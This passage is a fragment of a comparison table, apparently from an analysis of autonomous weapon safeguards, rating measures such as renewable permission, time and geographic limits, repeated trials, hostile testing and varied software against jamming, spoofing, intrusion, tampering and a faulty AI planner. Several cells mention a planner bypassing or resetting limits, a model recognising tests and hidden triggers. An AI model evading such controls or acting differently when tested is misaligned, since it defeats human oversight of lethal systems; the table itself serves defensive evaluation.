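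| Renewable permission | Limits attacks after contact is lost | Yes, once operators stop renewing | Only if the intruder cannot renew it | Yes, if the mechanism is intact | Yes, once operators stop renewing | Yes, if the planner cannot bypass it | Jamming disarms the weapon |
| Time limit | Limits how long the weapon attacks without contact | Limits duration | Limits duration, if the intruder cannot reset it | Limits duration, if nobody has altered it | Limits duration | Limits duration, if the planner cannot reset it | The mission may end too early |
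| Geographic limit | Yes, while navigation works | No; the boundary shifts too | Yes, if the intruder cannot change it | Yes, if nobody has altered it | Limits the area | Limits the area | Depends on a correct position |
| Repeated trials | Measure the response to lost signals | Measure the response to known false signals | No | Find crude tampering | Good for common conditions | Find some wrong aims, unless the model recognises tests | A clean record can create false confidence |
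| Hostile testing | Finds some weaknesses | Finds some weaknesses | Finds some weaknesses | Finds some weaknesses | Finds some rules an enemy could exploit | Finds some triggers | The list of flaws is itself worth stealing |
| Varied software | No | Little, if all use the same satellites | Limits the number of weapons affected | Limits the number of weapons affected | Helps if the programs make different mistakes | Helps if the training data differ | More programs to attack, and less testing of each |
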